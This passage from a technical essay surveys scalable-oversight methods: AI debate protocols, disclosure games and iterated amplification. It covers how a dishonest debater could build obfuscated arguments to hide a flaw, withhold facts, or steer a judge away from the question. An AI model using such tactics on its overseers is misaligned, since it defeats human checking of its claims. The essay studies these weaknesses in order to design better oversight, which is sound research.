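| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 2 |
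| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.88 | 0 |

After two rounds the judge has seen half the facts, including the four strongest, and is back at her prior. The second round moved her belief further from the full-information posterior. A short debate favours the side with a few strong facts over the side with many weak ones, even when the weak ones add up to more. It is still safer than listening to one side. If she had heard only the advocate for the claim, two facts would have taken her to 0.95. A short debate can also leave no gap between her belief and that posterior if the undisclosed facts happen to balance.

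Kovařík and Carey also show how a judge could bound the gap during the debate. If each debater reveals their strongest facts first, none of their remaining facts is stronger than the last one they revealed. After two rounds of the example, four relevant facts remain, none stronger than 1.5, so the gap is at most 6. That bound would allow the judge's probability to be anywhere between 0.002 and 0.998, a range too wide to help much.

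She could do better by watching how the debaters behave. In the third round the side against the claim turns to irrelevant facts, which suggests that it has no relevant ones left to use. If she knows that there were eight relevant facts, the remaining three must all favour the claim, with strengths of at most 0.5 each. Her full-information posterior is then somewhere between 0.62 and 0.88. But the judge in feature debate draws no such inference and treats the facts as if they had turned up by chance, even though interested parties chose them.

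### Judges who ask who chose the evidence

Economists have studied this inference since the early 1980s. In the simplest disclosure game, a single biased adviser has a piece of evidence that the judge can verify, and may reveal or withhold it. Everyone knows that the adviser has it, and disclosure costs nothing. An adviser with the most favourable possible evidence will reveal it. The judge then infers from silence that the evidence is less favourable than that, so an adviser with the next most favourable evidence reveals it too, and so on down to the least favourable. Through this process, called unravelling, a sufficiently sceptical judge learns everything from the adviser without a debate.

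*Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games* (Rappoport, 2025) lists several ways in which unravelling fails: disclosure may cost something, the direction of the sender's bias may depend on its evidence, or the receiver may not know what evidence the sender has. The last applies to nearly all oversight. Suppose a supplier who wants an update installed may have run a test. A good result would put the probability of a flaw at 0.05, a bad one at 0.15, and the two are equally likely. If the officer is certain that the supplier ran the test, she infers from silence that the probability is 0.15. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that the supplier ran it, she cannot tell a supplier with a bad result from one who never tested, so she infers a probability of only 0.133. If she thinks the chance is 50%, she infers 0.117.

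Rappoport proves a general version for the equilibrium that is best for the receiver. Whatever the receiver's preferences, a receiver who expects the sender to hold more evidence responds less favourably to every message, so a sender always prefers that others think it has less. Similarly, jurors who know more about forensics are less likely to convict on the same evidence, which lawyers call the "CSI effect". By this logic, a judge should be very sceptical of an AI system that has read everything, but for that she needs some idea of what K contains, which she seldom has.

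Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition between the parties may be unnecessary if the decision maker is sophisticated and well informed about the issues and the parties' preferences. If she is neither, competition is not generally enough, though it can reduce how sophisticated and well informed she needs to be when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. As Gentzkow and Kamenica restate the central condition, the parties disclose everything if, in each state of the world, at least one of them wants that state known.

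*A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) proves a similar result for two rivals who want opposite actions and can each disclose the exact state at no cost. If the receiver took the wrong action in some state, the sender who prefers the right one could prove what the state is, so this cannot happen in equilibrium. Competition therefore never leaves the receiver worse off than a monopoly would. The argument requires a sender who can prove the whole answer alone. In feature debate, a debater with N rounds can do this if the question depends on N facts, but not if it depends on N+1.

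A judge's sophistication may matter less than it seems. Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, model a jury that starts with biased beliefs and treats selected evidence as a random sample. The jury still reaches the full-information decision as long as both litigants choose to produce evidence. In the example with eight facts, however, an equally naive judge was off by 2 in log-odds after two rounds, so her accuracy must depend heavily on how the two sides disclose their evidence.

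Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, give an account of this. Two advocates each own a large pool of observations, of which one fifth are 9s and the rest are 4s. The true average is 5. One advocate wants a high verdict and the other a low one, and the receiver averages whatever they show. If each side gets equal time and may fill it as it likes, one shows only 9s and the other only 4s, and the receiver concludes 6.5. Now suppose instead that every observation has its own slot, which stays empty if its owner withholds it. The first advocate can fill only a fifth of its slots with 9s, and the second fills four fifths with 4s. The verdict c settles where the two pressures balance:

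$$\tfrac15\,(9-c) = \tfrac45\,(c-4),$$

which gives c = 5, the right answer.

A debate with N turns per side works like the first arrangement, because a debater who passes over a weak fact can use the turn for a strong one. In their model, when both sides draw on the same distribution of evidence and can move unused time freely, the verdict in large pools depends only on the most extreme observations possible and on how the time is divided, not on the truth. The expected squared error is then at least as large as if the receiver had ignored the evidence and used her prior mean. A debate about software could imitate the second arrangement by giving each side one slot per module, to fill with a finding about that module or leave blank. This removes the bias but still loses some precision. In the example with 9s and 4s, the variance of the verdict is 36% higher than under complete disclosure,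 according to Cao and Sun's formula.

Real judges probably fall between the two extremes. In the experiments that Cao and Sun cite, people trust selected evidence too much but make some allowance for the selection.

All of this assumes that disclosure is costless. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) shows that when disclosure is costly, adding a second sender can make the receiver worse off, even if the two senders have opposite biases. In the model, the receiver is fully rational, and each sender may or may not have received its own independent signal. Without costs, each sender discloses exactly as it would alone. With costs, a sender is undecided between disclosing and staying silent only if silence would leave the receiver with a less favourable opinion than the sender's own. But the sender expects a rival's evidence to move the receiver's opinion, on average,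 towards its own. This makes silence less harmful to the sender, so it is more inclined to stay silent. The receiver gains the rival's evidence but loses some of the first sender's, and the loss can be larger.

A penalty for concealment has the opposite effect. Each sender discloses more when there are others, and adding a sender always helps. This supports auditing AI debates for what the debaters left out. A developer can sometimes establish afterwards that a system withheld a relevant fact it knew, and could train against such omissions.

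A developer also controls the rule for choosing the winner. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, treat it as a design problem in which the true situation determines what arguments each debater has available. In one of their cases, a politician hears two economists and sets up a game that tests how much freedom each has in choosing examples, to gauge who has more of them. This addresses the weakness in the table above, where the judge had seen equally strong evidence on both sides after two rounds and needed to know which debater had more left to disclose.

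### Advisers whose claims the judge cannot check

Some recent models do not assume that the judge can verify what she hears. Hörner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, study a judge who must choose between an expert who knows the answer and a quack who knows nothing. Both want to be chosen. The answer is a number between −1 and 1, and the judge has a private estimate of it with a known maximum error. One application is a person comparing two chatbots, only one of which has the relevant information.

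In the equilibrium that is best for the judge, the expert tells the truth and the quack makes up answers with the same overall distribution as true ones. If only one answer fits the judge's estimate, it is the expert's, and she learns the truth. If both fit, she favours the more extreme one. This rule removes the quack's incentive to give moderate answers, which would fit her estimate more often, and keeps honesty optimal for the expert. With a maximum error of 0.1, the quack's answer fits slightly less than 10% of the time, and the judge picks the expert in about 95% of cases. No more elaborate form of debate would help her identify the expert more often, and the remaining gap depends on how much she knew to begin with.

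*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) considers a user, Alice, who consults several AI systems with goals of their own. The systems all see the same information, which Alice lacks, and she may have some that they lack. The benchmark is the expected utility she would get by choosing the best action given everyone's information, that is, by acting on her full-information posterior. Each provider commits to a rule for how its system will converse. Alice knows these rules, talks to the systems and acts on what she has learned.

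The central assumption is that some weighted average of the systems' utility functions comes within ε of Alice's, up to a constant. In one example, a doctor consults medical AIs whose utility functions each reward good treatment but also favour one company's drugs. Every prescription that benefits one company harms the others, so the biases cancel in the average.

If a single perfectly aligned system could teach Alice her best action, then in every equilibrium her utility is within 2ε of what she would get from that system, which here is the benchmark. Any one of the systems could switch to the conversation rule that an aligned system would use, and the outcome would be the same whichever one switched. In equilibrium no system gains by switching, so the weighted average of their utilities would not rise either. That average nearly matches Alice's utility, so she would gain almost nothing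 from the switch and her utility must already be close to the benchmark.

Debaters who care only about winning do not meet this assumption. Suppose one wants the officer to install the update and the other wants her to hold it back, whether or not it is flawed. Her utility depends on the flaw, but no weighted average of their goals does. If the points she used earlier (1 for installing a sound update, −2 for a flawed one, 0 for holding back) are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the closest average differs from her utility by 0.5. She is then guaranteed only her best possible utility minus 1, which is at most 0, the lowest value on the scale. An earlier theorem by Ravindran and Cui gives conditions under which senders with exactly opposed aims fully reveal what they know, but Collina and colleagues point out that these conditions cannot hold when there are more possible states of the world than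 actions, as there are for an officer who can only install or hold back.

The basic version also requires unusual abilities of Alice, who must know every system's conversation rule and respond perfectly. Two variants require less. In one, she reports her current estimates honestly in each round and chooses her final action with some randomness. She still does nearly as well as she would with an aligned system, if such a system could teach her roughly what each action is worth. In the other, she tries every system, estimates how well she would do with each, and then consults only the best. This variant requires no assumption about how the information is distributed, but her utility must still be close to a weighted average of the systems' utilities.

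## Debate that breaks a claim into smaller claims

In feature debate, debaters could only disclose facts, so the side defending a sound update had to reveal its 40 modules one at a time. If debaters can also make claims, most of those disclosures become unnecessary. One debater claims that every module is sound, and the other has to name one that isn't. The officer checks only that module. If it is still too large for her to check, the debaters split it again.

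### One path down the tree

Irving and colleagues had this kind of debate in mind in 2018. In their introductory example, two debaters advise a traveller on where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska, then Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They don't discuss other considerations, such as the beaches. The debate stops when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

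The judge sees only this one path through the tree of possible arguments, but she learns something about the rest because each debater makes its best reply at every turn. If Alice had a stronger objection to Bali than the passport, she would have used it.

Counting primes shows how much work this can save the judge. Suppose Alice and Bob are debating how many primes there are below 2³⁰, which is about a billion. Alice gives a total for the whole range and another for its lower half, which together imply a total for the upper half. If her overall total is wrong, the total for at least one half is also wrong, and Bob picks a half that he says is wrong. They repeat this with the half he picks, and after 30 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do some subtraction and test that number for primality.

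To see how far the method could go, Irving and colleagues replace the judge with an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the length of the question. Alone, this algorithm can solve the problems in the class P. If an AI system proposes solutions for it to check, it can solve those in NP. When two debaters can exchange a polynomial number of statements, optimal play gives the right answer to every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. They include perfect play in any board game of limited length, and simulating a physical process for exponentially many steps.

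The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. In the prime example, Bob has to know which half contains the false count, and he may have to count the primes himself to find out. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy. They write that debate in practice depends on whether it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", which only experiments can settle.

### Arguments with a hidden flaw

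In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano report experiments in which people debated physics problems before human judges. They changed the rules to close several loopholes. For example, some debaters used a vague term and later gave it whatever meaning suited them, so the new rules let an opponent question a copy of the debater who had not seen the rest of the debate. With human debaters, a teammate played the copy. But they found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the argument contains a flaw but neither can find it.

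A simple example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. An honest debater can run a primality test to show that the number has factors. A dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that no factor lies below X and none lies above it. At least one of these claims is false. An honest debater who could reliably identify a false claim, round after round, could factor the number, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. If the honest debater guesses, the debate almost always ends at a small range that contains no factor, so the judge sees a true claim.

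Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this particular argument, since everyone knows factors are hard to find. They also give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The debater chooses a statement A that has about an even chance of being true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, and neither debater knows which. The debater can split each statement again in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, of which one is false.

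Honest arguments can look much like dishonest ones. In one honest physics argument, Barnes and Christiano had about 30 claims after expanding less than half the tree. The largest disagreement at the ends of the branches was over whether a claim's probability was nearly 100% or 96%. The judge often had to be 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest side. A commenter suggested that the honest debater start a debate about whether the argument looks suspicious. But an expert's suspicion often comes from having worked many similar problems, which is hard to convey to a layperson in steps.

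Limiting the honest debater to polynomial time shrinks the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to a much smaller class called MA. Roughly, MA contains problems where the debater can write out the whole argument and a fast judge with access to random numbers can check it. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong. Researchers have since pursued both possibilities in later protocols.

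### Writing the whole argument out

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), Alice must write out every step. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks it. Alice can no longer hide a flaw, because Bob can go through the steps one at a time.

Their model includes a human-judgement oracle, which stands in for the human and answers any single small question. The debaters predict its answers from what they have learned in training, so only the judge's own questions take human time. If the argument has T steps, the honest debater needs little more than T steps of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge asks the same number of questions however large T is.

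Another version uses probabilities because people do not always give the same answer. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn, and tells the AI to leave out studies with clear flaws. Alice leaves one out and predicts that three quarters of human raters would call it flawed. If Bob objects, raters look at that study, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to three quarters. This version requires that the final result not be too sensitive to the raters' probabilities. If a small change in all of them can change the result's probability by up to K times as much, the number of questions grows with K². In an argument that needs every answer to be right, K can be as large as T, and the saving disappears.

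A larger difficulty is that Alice must be able to write the argument in steps a human can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that an AI system may know an answer through shortcuts it learned from its training data. Suppose it solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and each would take 1,000 steps to explain to a person, so the full explanation has a million steps. If the debaters expand only the step they disagree about, they write 2,000 steps. But Alice can then choose steps that neither debater knows how to evaluate, which makes an obfuscated argument possible again.

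### Putting probabilities on the parts

In the RSA-2048 example, Bob knew that Alice was wrong but lost because he could not say where. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a debate in which Bob does not have to locate the error. Alice splits the claim into parts, and Bob gives a probability for each. Alice then picks a part where she thinks his probability is wrong, says whether she thinks it is too high or too low, and splits that part in turn. In every round, she is rewarded if Bob's new probabilities contradict his old one in the direction she named. In the last round, the human's answer replaces Bob's new probabilities. If Bob gave the final claim a probability of 0.9 and Alice said this was too high, she gains 0.9 if the human calls the claim false and loses 0.1 if the human calls it true.

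Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, nine of them true, and nobody can tell which part is false. Bob says that the claim is false and that each part is 90% likely to be true. Alice can't give more accurate probabilities, so on average she gains nothing by challenging his.

Bob could say exactly the same if all ten parts were true and Alice were honest. Each of his probabilities would then be off by only 0.1, which leaves her little to win, although he would be completely wrong about the claim itself. The protocol therefore favours honest arguments only if they are stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong. A claim that needs all ten parts has ρ = 10. (An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made its main theorem fail. The three authors who found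 and fixed the error later helped to write the protocol described next.)

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can earn a positive expected reward if her argument is stable and she can answer every question it raises. They also prove that for any dishonest Alice, even one whose argument is unstable, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward low using somewhat more computing power than she has. Because this average is taken over questions, she may still lie successfully on some of them. Bob's extra computation grows exponentially with the number of parts in each split, so each split can have only a few parts. The proof constructs Bob using the true answers, so developers would have to rely on training to find him.

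### Checking a claim at random

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) remove the averaging in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Alice splits her claim into parts and states which parts are true. Bob may object that her conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes in the parts. He can establish this by calculation, and if he is right, Alice loses at once. Otherwise he picks one part at random, and they continue with that part.

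Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers are sound and support it. Alice says 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she must be lying about at least 17 of the 66. Checking one of the 66 at random therefore has at least a 17 in 66 chance of finding a lie, or about 1 in 4. If she says 50 do, a single lie is enough to change the result, and Bob has to check all 50 to be sure.

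| Papers Alice says support the claim | Fewest lies if the claim is false | Chance that one random check finds a lie | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

The last column gives the fractional block sensitivity, which is an exact form of stability. To calculate it, give each part i a weight tᵢ of at least zero, such that every set of mistakes B that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight that achieves this:

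$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every such } B.$$

With 66 supporting papers, a weight of 1/17 on each gives a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. Bob picks parts in proportion to their weights, so if the conclusion is false, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one, even without knowing where the flaw is.

A claim about a single paper may itself need splitting. Suppose there are three levels, with 99 parts at each split. Checking the whole tree would mean checking 99³ = 970,299 claims. If the sensitivity is never above 4, one debate has at least a 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64, chance of catching a false conclusion. About 190 debates would catch it with 95% probability. In this protocol, honest play is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee applies to every question separately.

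The number of levels also has to stay small. The false argument about RSA-2048 splits in two each round, so its sensitivity is only 2, but it takes more than a thousand rounds to reach single candidate factors. The chance of catching the lie in one debate could then be as low as 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

Li and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. Suppose Bob and the judge together consult the human-judgement oracle m times on a tree with d levels and a sensitivity of at least ρ at every split. However they spread their questions, some set of final claims would overturn the conclusion if false, but Bob and the judge examine those claims with probability at most m/ρᵈ. If those claims are false, Bob and the judge will usually see exactly what an honest Alice would have shown them. With ρ = 4 and three levels, they need at least 52 consultations to be right 90% of the time both when Alice is honest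 and when those claims are false. Bob's own predictions of the human's answers count towards this number.

The bound assumes that nobody can learn about human judgement except by asking for answers. It also leaves open whether a protocol could use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) does without Bob in some cases. Its method works if the result stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong, which implies low sensitivity, or if the oracle has a certain algebraic structure. It is hard to see why human judgement would have such a structure.

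Requiring low sensitivity seriously restricts the security officer. The claim that all 40 modules are sound has a sensitivity of 40, so with a limit of 4, Alice loses if she argues for it in that form, even if it is true. The claim that the update is flawed has a sensitivity of only 1 if she names the faulty module. To defend a sound update, she would need overlapping evidence, such as tests that together cover each function several times. Mathematical proofs usually have the same problem because every step is essential. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer formally check the parts of an argument that are proofs and leaving the rest to debate.

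### What the small answers add up to

The last three protocols all define the right answer as the result of applying an agreed rule to the human's answers to small questions. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the aim as producing the incentives that training would have if human judgement were unlimited. Unlimited here means that a human answers every small question, though no one person has to consider all the answers together.

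This target can differ from the judge's full-information posterior even if every small answer is correct. Suppose that all 99 papers are sound, and that 66 support the claim and 33 count against it. Alice says so, Bob finds no lie, and the debate returns "yes" without anyone breaking a rule. But 60 of the 66 supporting papers analyse the same survey, and each of the other papers has its own data. A judge who read all 99 would count seven independent results for the claim and 33 against it. If she starts at even odds and each result has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 in its own direction, she ends with a probability below 1% that the claim is true.

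*Automated alignment is harder than you think* identifies correlated evidence as a general weakness of debate and similar protocols, which have no good way to combine it. The rule could count each data set once, but a judge who has not read the papers has no reason to ask for that when the parties agree on the rule. Barnes and Christiano partly addressed this in their experiments. Each round included an extra question about which answer the stated claims supported when taken together, and a debater could choose to argue about that instead. This gives Bob a way to mention the survey, but the judge then has to weigh the papers together, which splitting the question was meant to avoid.

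The debate's result can also be a better guide than the judge's belief after reading everything. A judge who reads a 10,000-line calculation from beginning to end may well miss a wrong sign that she would spot at once if Bob showed her the line.

The probabilities also have different meanings. Alice is predicting how raters will vote. She might read a study carefully, be almost certain that it is flawed, and still predict that only three quarters of raters will call it flawed.

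### When the small answers are wrong

Even if the theory counts human answers as correct by definition, the officer needs them to be true. She can reduce the effect of random mistakes by asking several people, but this doesn't help if most of them would make the same mistake. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn that evaluators' biases can lead to such systematic errors.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes guarding against such errors by letting Bob change some of the human's answers. Suppose people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which. Bob may replace the human's answers on any set of questions up to that fraction with whatever answers he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would still hold whichever ε of the answers were wrong.

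That test is strict for an argument with several levels. If every true claim in the three-level tree is supported by exactly 66 of its 99 parts, overturning the conclusion takes 17³ = 4,913 wrong answers out of 970,299, or about 0.5%. With a single level, it would take 17 out of 99, or 17%. So if Bob is allowed to change 1% of the answers in the three-level tree, Alice loses even though she is right.

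The fraction also depends on which questions it covers. People may be right about 99% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters may steer towards strange ones that fall mostly in the remaining 1%. Developers can see which questions the debates produce, but they would still have to assume an error rate for them. In the comments, a reader asked how anyone could choose ε without an answer key, and worried that Bob could use his whole error allowance on the few questions that matter to the dispute, since these are a tiny share of all possible questions. One reply suggested giving a sample of questions to larger teams with more time and expertise. Another suggested raising ε until the system stopped making useful progress and then lowering it a little, which bases the safety margin on how high ε can be while the system remains useful.

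### What the judge rewards

The formal protocols specify exactly how the judge decides who wins, but the rules are less clear when a human judges a debate in ordinary language. Abram Demski (2020), in *How should AI debate be judged?*, considers the obvious rule that the judge favours whichever answer she thinks more likely to be true. He imagines a judge who can add only two numbers at a time and needs the total of a long list. Alice answers first, saying 92 without explanation. Bob says 91 and explains that the first half of the list comes to 50 and the second to 41. The judge can confirm that 50 and 41 make 91, but not that either figure is right. If she also knows that the debater who answers first is usually honest, she will side with Alice. Alice therefore learns to explain nothing, since any further statement would give Bob something to attack.

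Christiano answered that the judge should consider how much time remains. If nobody challenges a statement and N rounds remain, she should assume that the debater could have defended it for N rounds. With no time left, she gives her best guess. Under this rule, Bob gets credit for his breakdown, and Alice can challenge it if it is false. Christiano called it an open research question how much a judge can infer from a claim being defensible for N rounds. Another commenter proposed asking yes-or-no questions and assigning each debater a side, so that answering first carries no information. Demski agreed that this greatly reduced his concern. In a later post, *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski suggested scoring each exchange separately, with a debater gaining one point for an apparently decisive rebuttal and losing two for suffering one.

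Under Christiano's rule, the judge reports what she would believe if the unchallenged claims could be defended, which may differ from what she actually believes. Even a perfectly informed judge might have reasons not to report her own belief. In *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question*, Joe Collman points out that a verdict also has consequences, because it trains the debaters. If two debaters are asked for 2 + 2, Alice might say 4, while Bob instead describes a practical way to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe and argues that rewarding such answers would do far more good than rewarding arithmetic. A judge who cares about consequences may choose Bob even though she is sure the answer is 4.

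Readers asked why the judge would reward Bob when she could reward Alice and still use Bob's information. Collman replied that if the question is when to have lunch and one debater answers that the building is on fire, a sensible judge wants to encourage that sort of answer in future. Another reader objected that if ignoring the question is a bad habit, a rational judge will see this and refuse to reward it. Collman thinks ignoring the question will sometimes be the right choice, and that this makes it dangerous. Once good systems sometimes do it, developers can no longer treat an irrelevant answer as a sign that something has gone wrong.

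He is nearly certain that the problem arises under optimal play, but much less sure when it would appear in practice. Multiple-choice questions would mostly prevent it, though they limit what people can ask. He also expects less trouble when the judge decides one small claim at a time, because she sees little of the argument for breaking the rules. Even then, he would not rule out a superintelligent debater persuading a well-trained judge to break them within 1,000 characters.

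## Amplification and the tree of consulted humans

A debate shows the judge one path through a tree of claims and relies on the debaters to choose it well. Iterated amplification covers the whole tree by having copies of an AI system answer the subquestions, with no opposing debaters.

### Training a model to imitate a person with help

Suppose the security officer has an hour to decide whether an update is safe, and a model X that answers questions. She asks X whether the update changes how the software stores passwords, whether it opens new network connections, and so on, and then gives her own verdict. Christiano and colleagues write Amplifyᴴ(X) for this combination of a human H and several copies of X. Their training method runs four processes side by side:

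1. The human answers sample questions with X's help, while the developers record every subquestion she asks and her final answer.
2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to predict what she would ask and conclude.
3. H′ takes her place and, again with X's help, answers many more questions.
4. X learns to produce those answers directly, without asking subquestions.

X starts out answering at random, so at first the human can answer only the questions she could answer alone, and X learns to copy those answers. She can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into ones X can already answer, and X learns those answers too. After several rounds, a single answer from X replaces the work of a large team. If everyone asks ten subquestions and the tree has six levels below the officer, the team has about 1.1 million members.

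Hubinger, in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), calls the simplest version imitative amplification: developers repeatedly train a model to imitate a human who has access to that model. If all goes well, the process approaches HCH, which stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". HCH is a person with a machine that answers every question exactly as that person would with the same machine. If A(Q) is HCH's answer to a question Q, and H(Q, A) is what the person would answer with access to A, then

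$$A(Q) = H(Q, A) \quad \text{for every question } Q.$$

Christiano's "considered judgement", with its few days and its oracle, has the same form.

The 2018 experiments used five toy problems, with a hand-written program in place of the human. In one, the task was to find where an item ends up after the same shuffle of 64 items is repeated many times. The program could look up the effect of one shuffle. To find an item's position after 40 shuffles, it asked where the item would be after 20, then where an item in that position would be after 20 more. X learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that, because a program did the splitting, the results don't show whether people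 can split the questions they care about.

### What the parts leave out

Factored cognition is the idea that people can solve hard problems in small pieces, with nobody seeing the whole. HCH depends on it, because HCH returns what the officer would conclude from short reports by people who each read a little. That conclusion matches her full-information posterior only if the reports preserve everything that matters to the verdict.

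Finding the second-smallest number in a list of 10,000 is easy to split among 100 copies, each taking 100 numbers, provided the officer asks each copy for its two smallest. The answer is always among those reports, but it may be missing if each copy reports only the second-smallest number in its part. The chain of 40 multiplications that defeated the debaters in feature debate is also easy. One copy checks each step for a sign error, and the person above counts the errors.

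Weighing evidence can be divided among copies just as well when the pieces of evidence are independent given the answer. Each copy reports how far its piece should move the officer's log-odds, and the officer adds up the reports to reach her full-information posterior without reading any of the evidence.

When the evidence lies in how several weak clues fit together, dividing the clues among copies can lose all of it. Suppose the logs show that a programmer changed the code at 3 a.m., that someone deleted a test, and that a reviewer approved the change within a minute. Each clue appears in 20% of sound updates and 20% of flawed ones. In sound updates the clues are independent, but in flawed updates they always appear together, because a saboteur leaves all three. A copy that sees only one clue reports a likelihood ratio of 1, which is correct. Three such reports leave the officer at her prior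 of 0.1. But the three clues appear together in 20% of flawed updates and only 0.8% of sound ones, a ratio of 25, so a reader of the whole log would reach 0.74. The gap is 3.2 in log-odds, even though no one in the tree has made a mistake.

The officer could instead ask whether each event happened and judge the combination herself. This is easy with three clues, but with 3,000 lines of logs, someone has to decide which details to report to her before anyone knows which of them fit together. If they reported everything, she would have to read the whole log.

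The research organisation Ought (2020) encountered this difficulty in an experiment with film reviews. An expert read a whole review by Roger Ebert, wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations. Another expert added quotations against the claim. Judges who had not read the review each rated individual steps of the argument, and the claim passed only if every step passed.

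For some false claims, a quotation alone made the claim more than 60% likely, while the whole review made it less than 10% likely. One review called a film's activists kids and brats, which could suggest schoolchildren, but details scattered through the text showed that they were adults. A judge who sees only the quotation is then more than 2.6 away from the full-information posterior in log-odds. Another review had a paragraph that was favourable as a whole, although no single sentence in it revealed much about the film's quality. Across 49 claims, the method classified 69% correctly with a scoring rule that Ought chose afterwards to suit the data. Other scoring rules gave as little as 55%, hardly better than guessing.

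*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that a model that hands subtasks to fresh copies of itself can solve any computable problem, and that copies with a working space of size S are enough for computations of up to exp(O(S)) steps. In principle, then, a tree of people could reproduce the officer's reading of the whole log if someone could write that reading down as a program. Nobody can, so the scheme is limited to the ways of splitting the question that the officer thinks of.

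The trained model, X, may not share the tree's limits. In the 2018 experiments, X processed all the facts about a problem at once, while the model that imitated the human never did. Christiano and colleagues note that X may learn to treat a problem as a whole, which can be much more efficient. But its training target is still the tree's answer. If X combined the three clues correctly and answered 0.74, training would push it back towards 0.1.

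### Splitting questions among language models

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, separate the loss from splitting a long text into three parts:

$$L_{\text{system}} = L_{\text{task}} + L_{\text{combiner}} + L_{\text{model}}.$$

The task loss is the loss that remains even when every copy sends the best report the format allows and an ideal combiner puts the reports together. The combiner loss comes from using a real combiner, and the model loss comes from the copies' mistakes. Each is the negative logarithm of the share of the score kept at that stage. If the best possible reports keep 80% of the score, a real combiner keeps 95% of that, and real copies keep 90% of what is left, the system scores 68% of the ideal. Better models could raise this to 80% but no further. Xu and colleagues use the term "Silo Effect" for tasks where the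 task loss dominates.

They also found that models get worse as their input gets longer, and that on very long inputs a weaker model working in parts could beat GPT-4o reading everything at once. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let a model write code to search a long text and call itself on pieces of it. This method handled inputs more than ten times longer than the model could normally take in. With GPT-5, it scored a median of 26% higher than compaction, which condenses long inputs. A real reader given all the evidence can therefore do worse than a tree, even though an ideal reader could not.

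*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tests scattered evidence more directly. In one of its 65 tasks, four AI agents choose where to send people in an emergency. All four are told that a bridge leads to one town, a tunnel leads to another, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails up a hill. One agent is also told that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact means much alone, but together they rule out the bridge. The other two agents have a similar pair of facts about the tunnel, so the hill is the right choice.

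Across 15 models, groups with the facts divided among them chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents who had all the facts. The drop is probably larger than it would be on ordinary questions, because the tasks are built so that the shared facts favour a wrong option. The agents also talked as equals, with nobody in charge of splitting the question. But the main cause of the drop applies to a tree as well. The agents could use a fact once someone mentioned it, but they did not ask what the others might know, and the officer at the top of a tree must ask about facts she doesn't know exist. Structured information sharing helped substantially, but *Consilience* (2026) describes existing methods for such groups as only partial solutions. It also cites a meta-analysis in which human groups did worse when their information was scattered.

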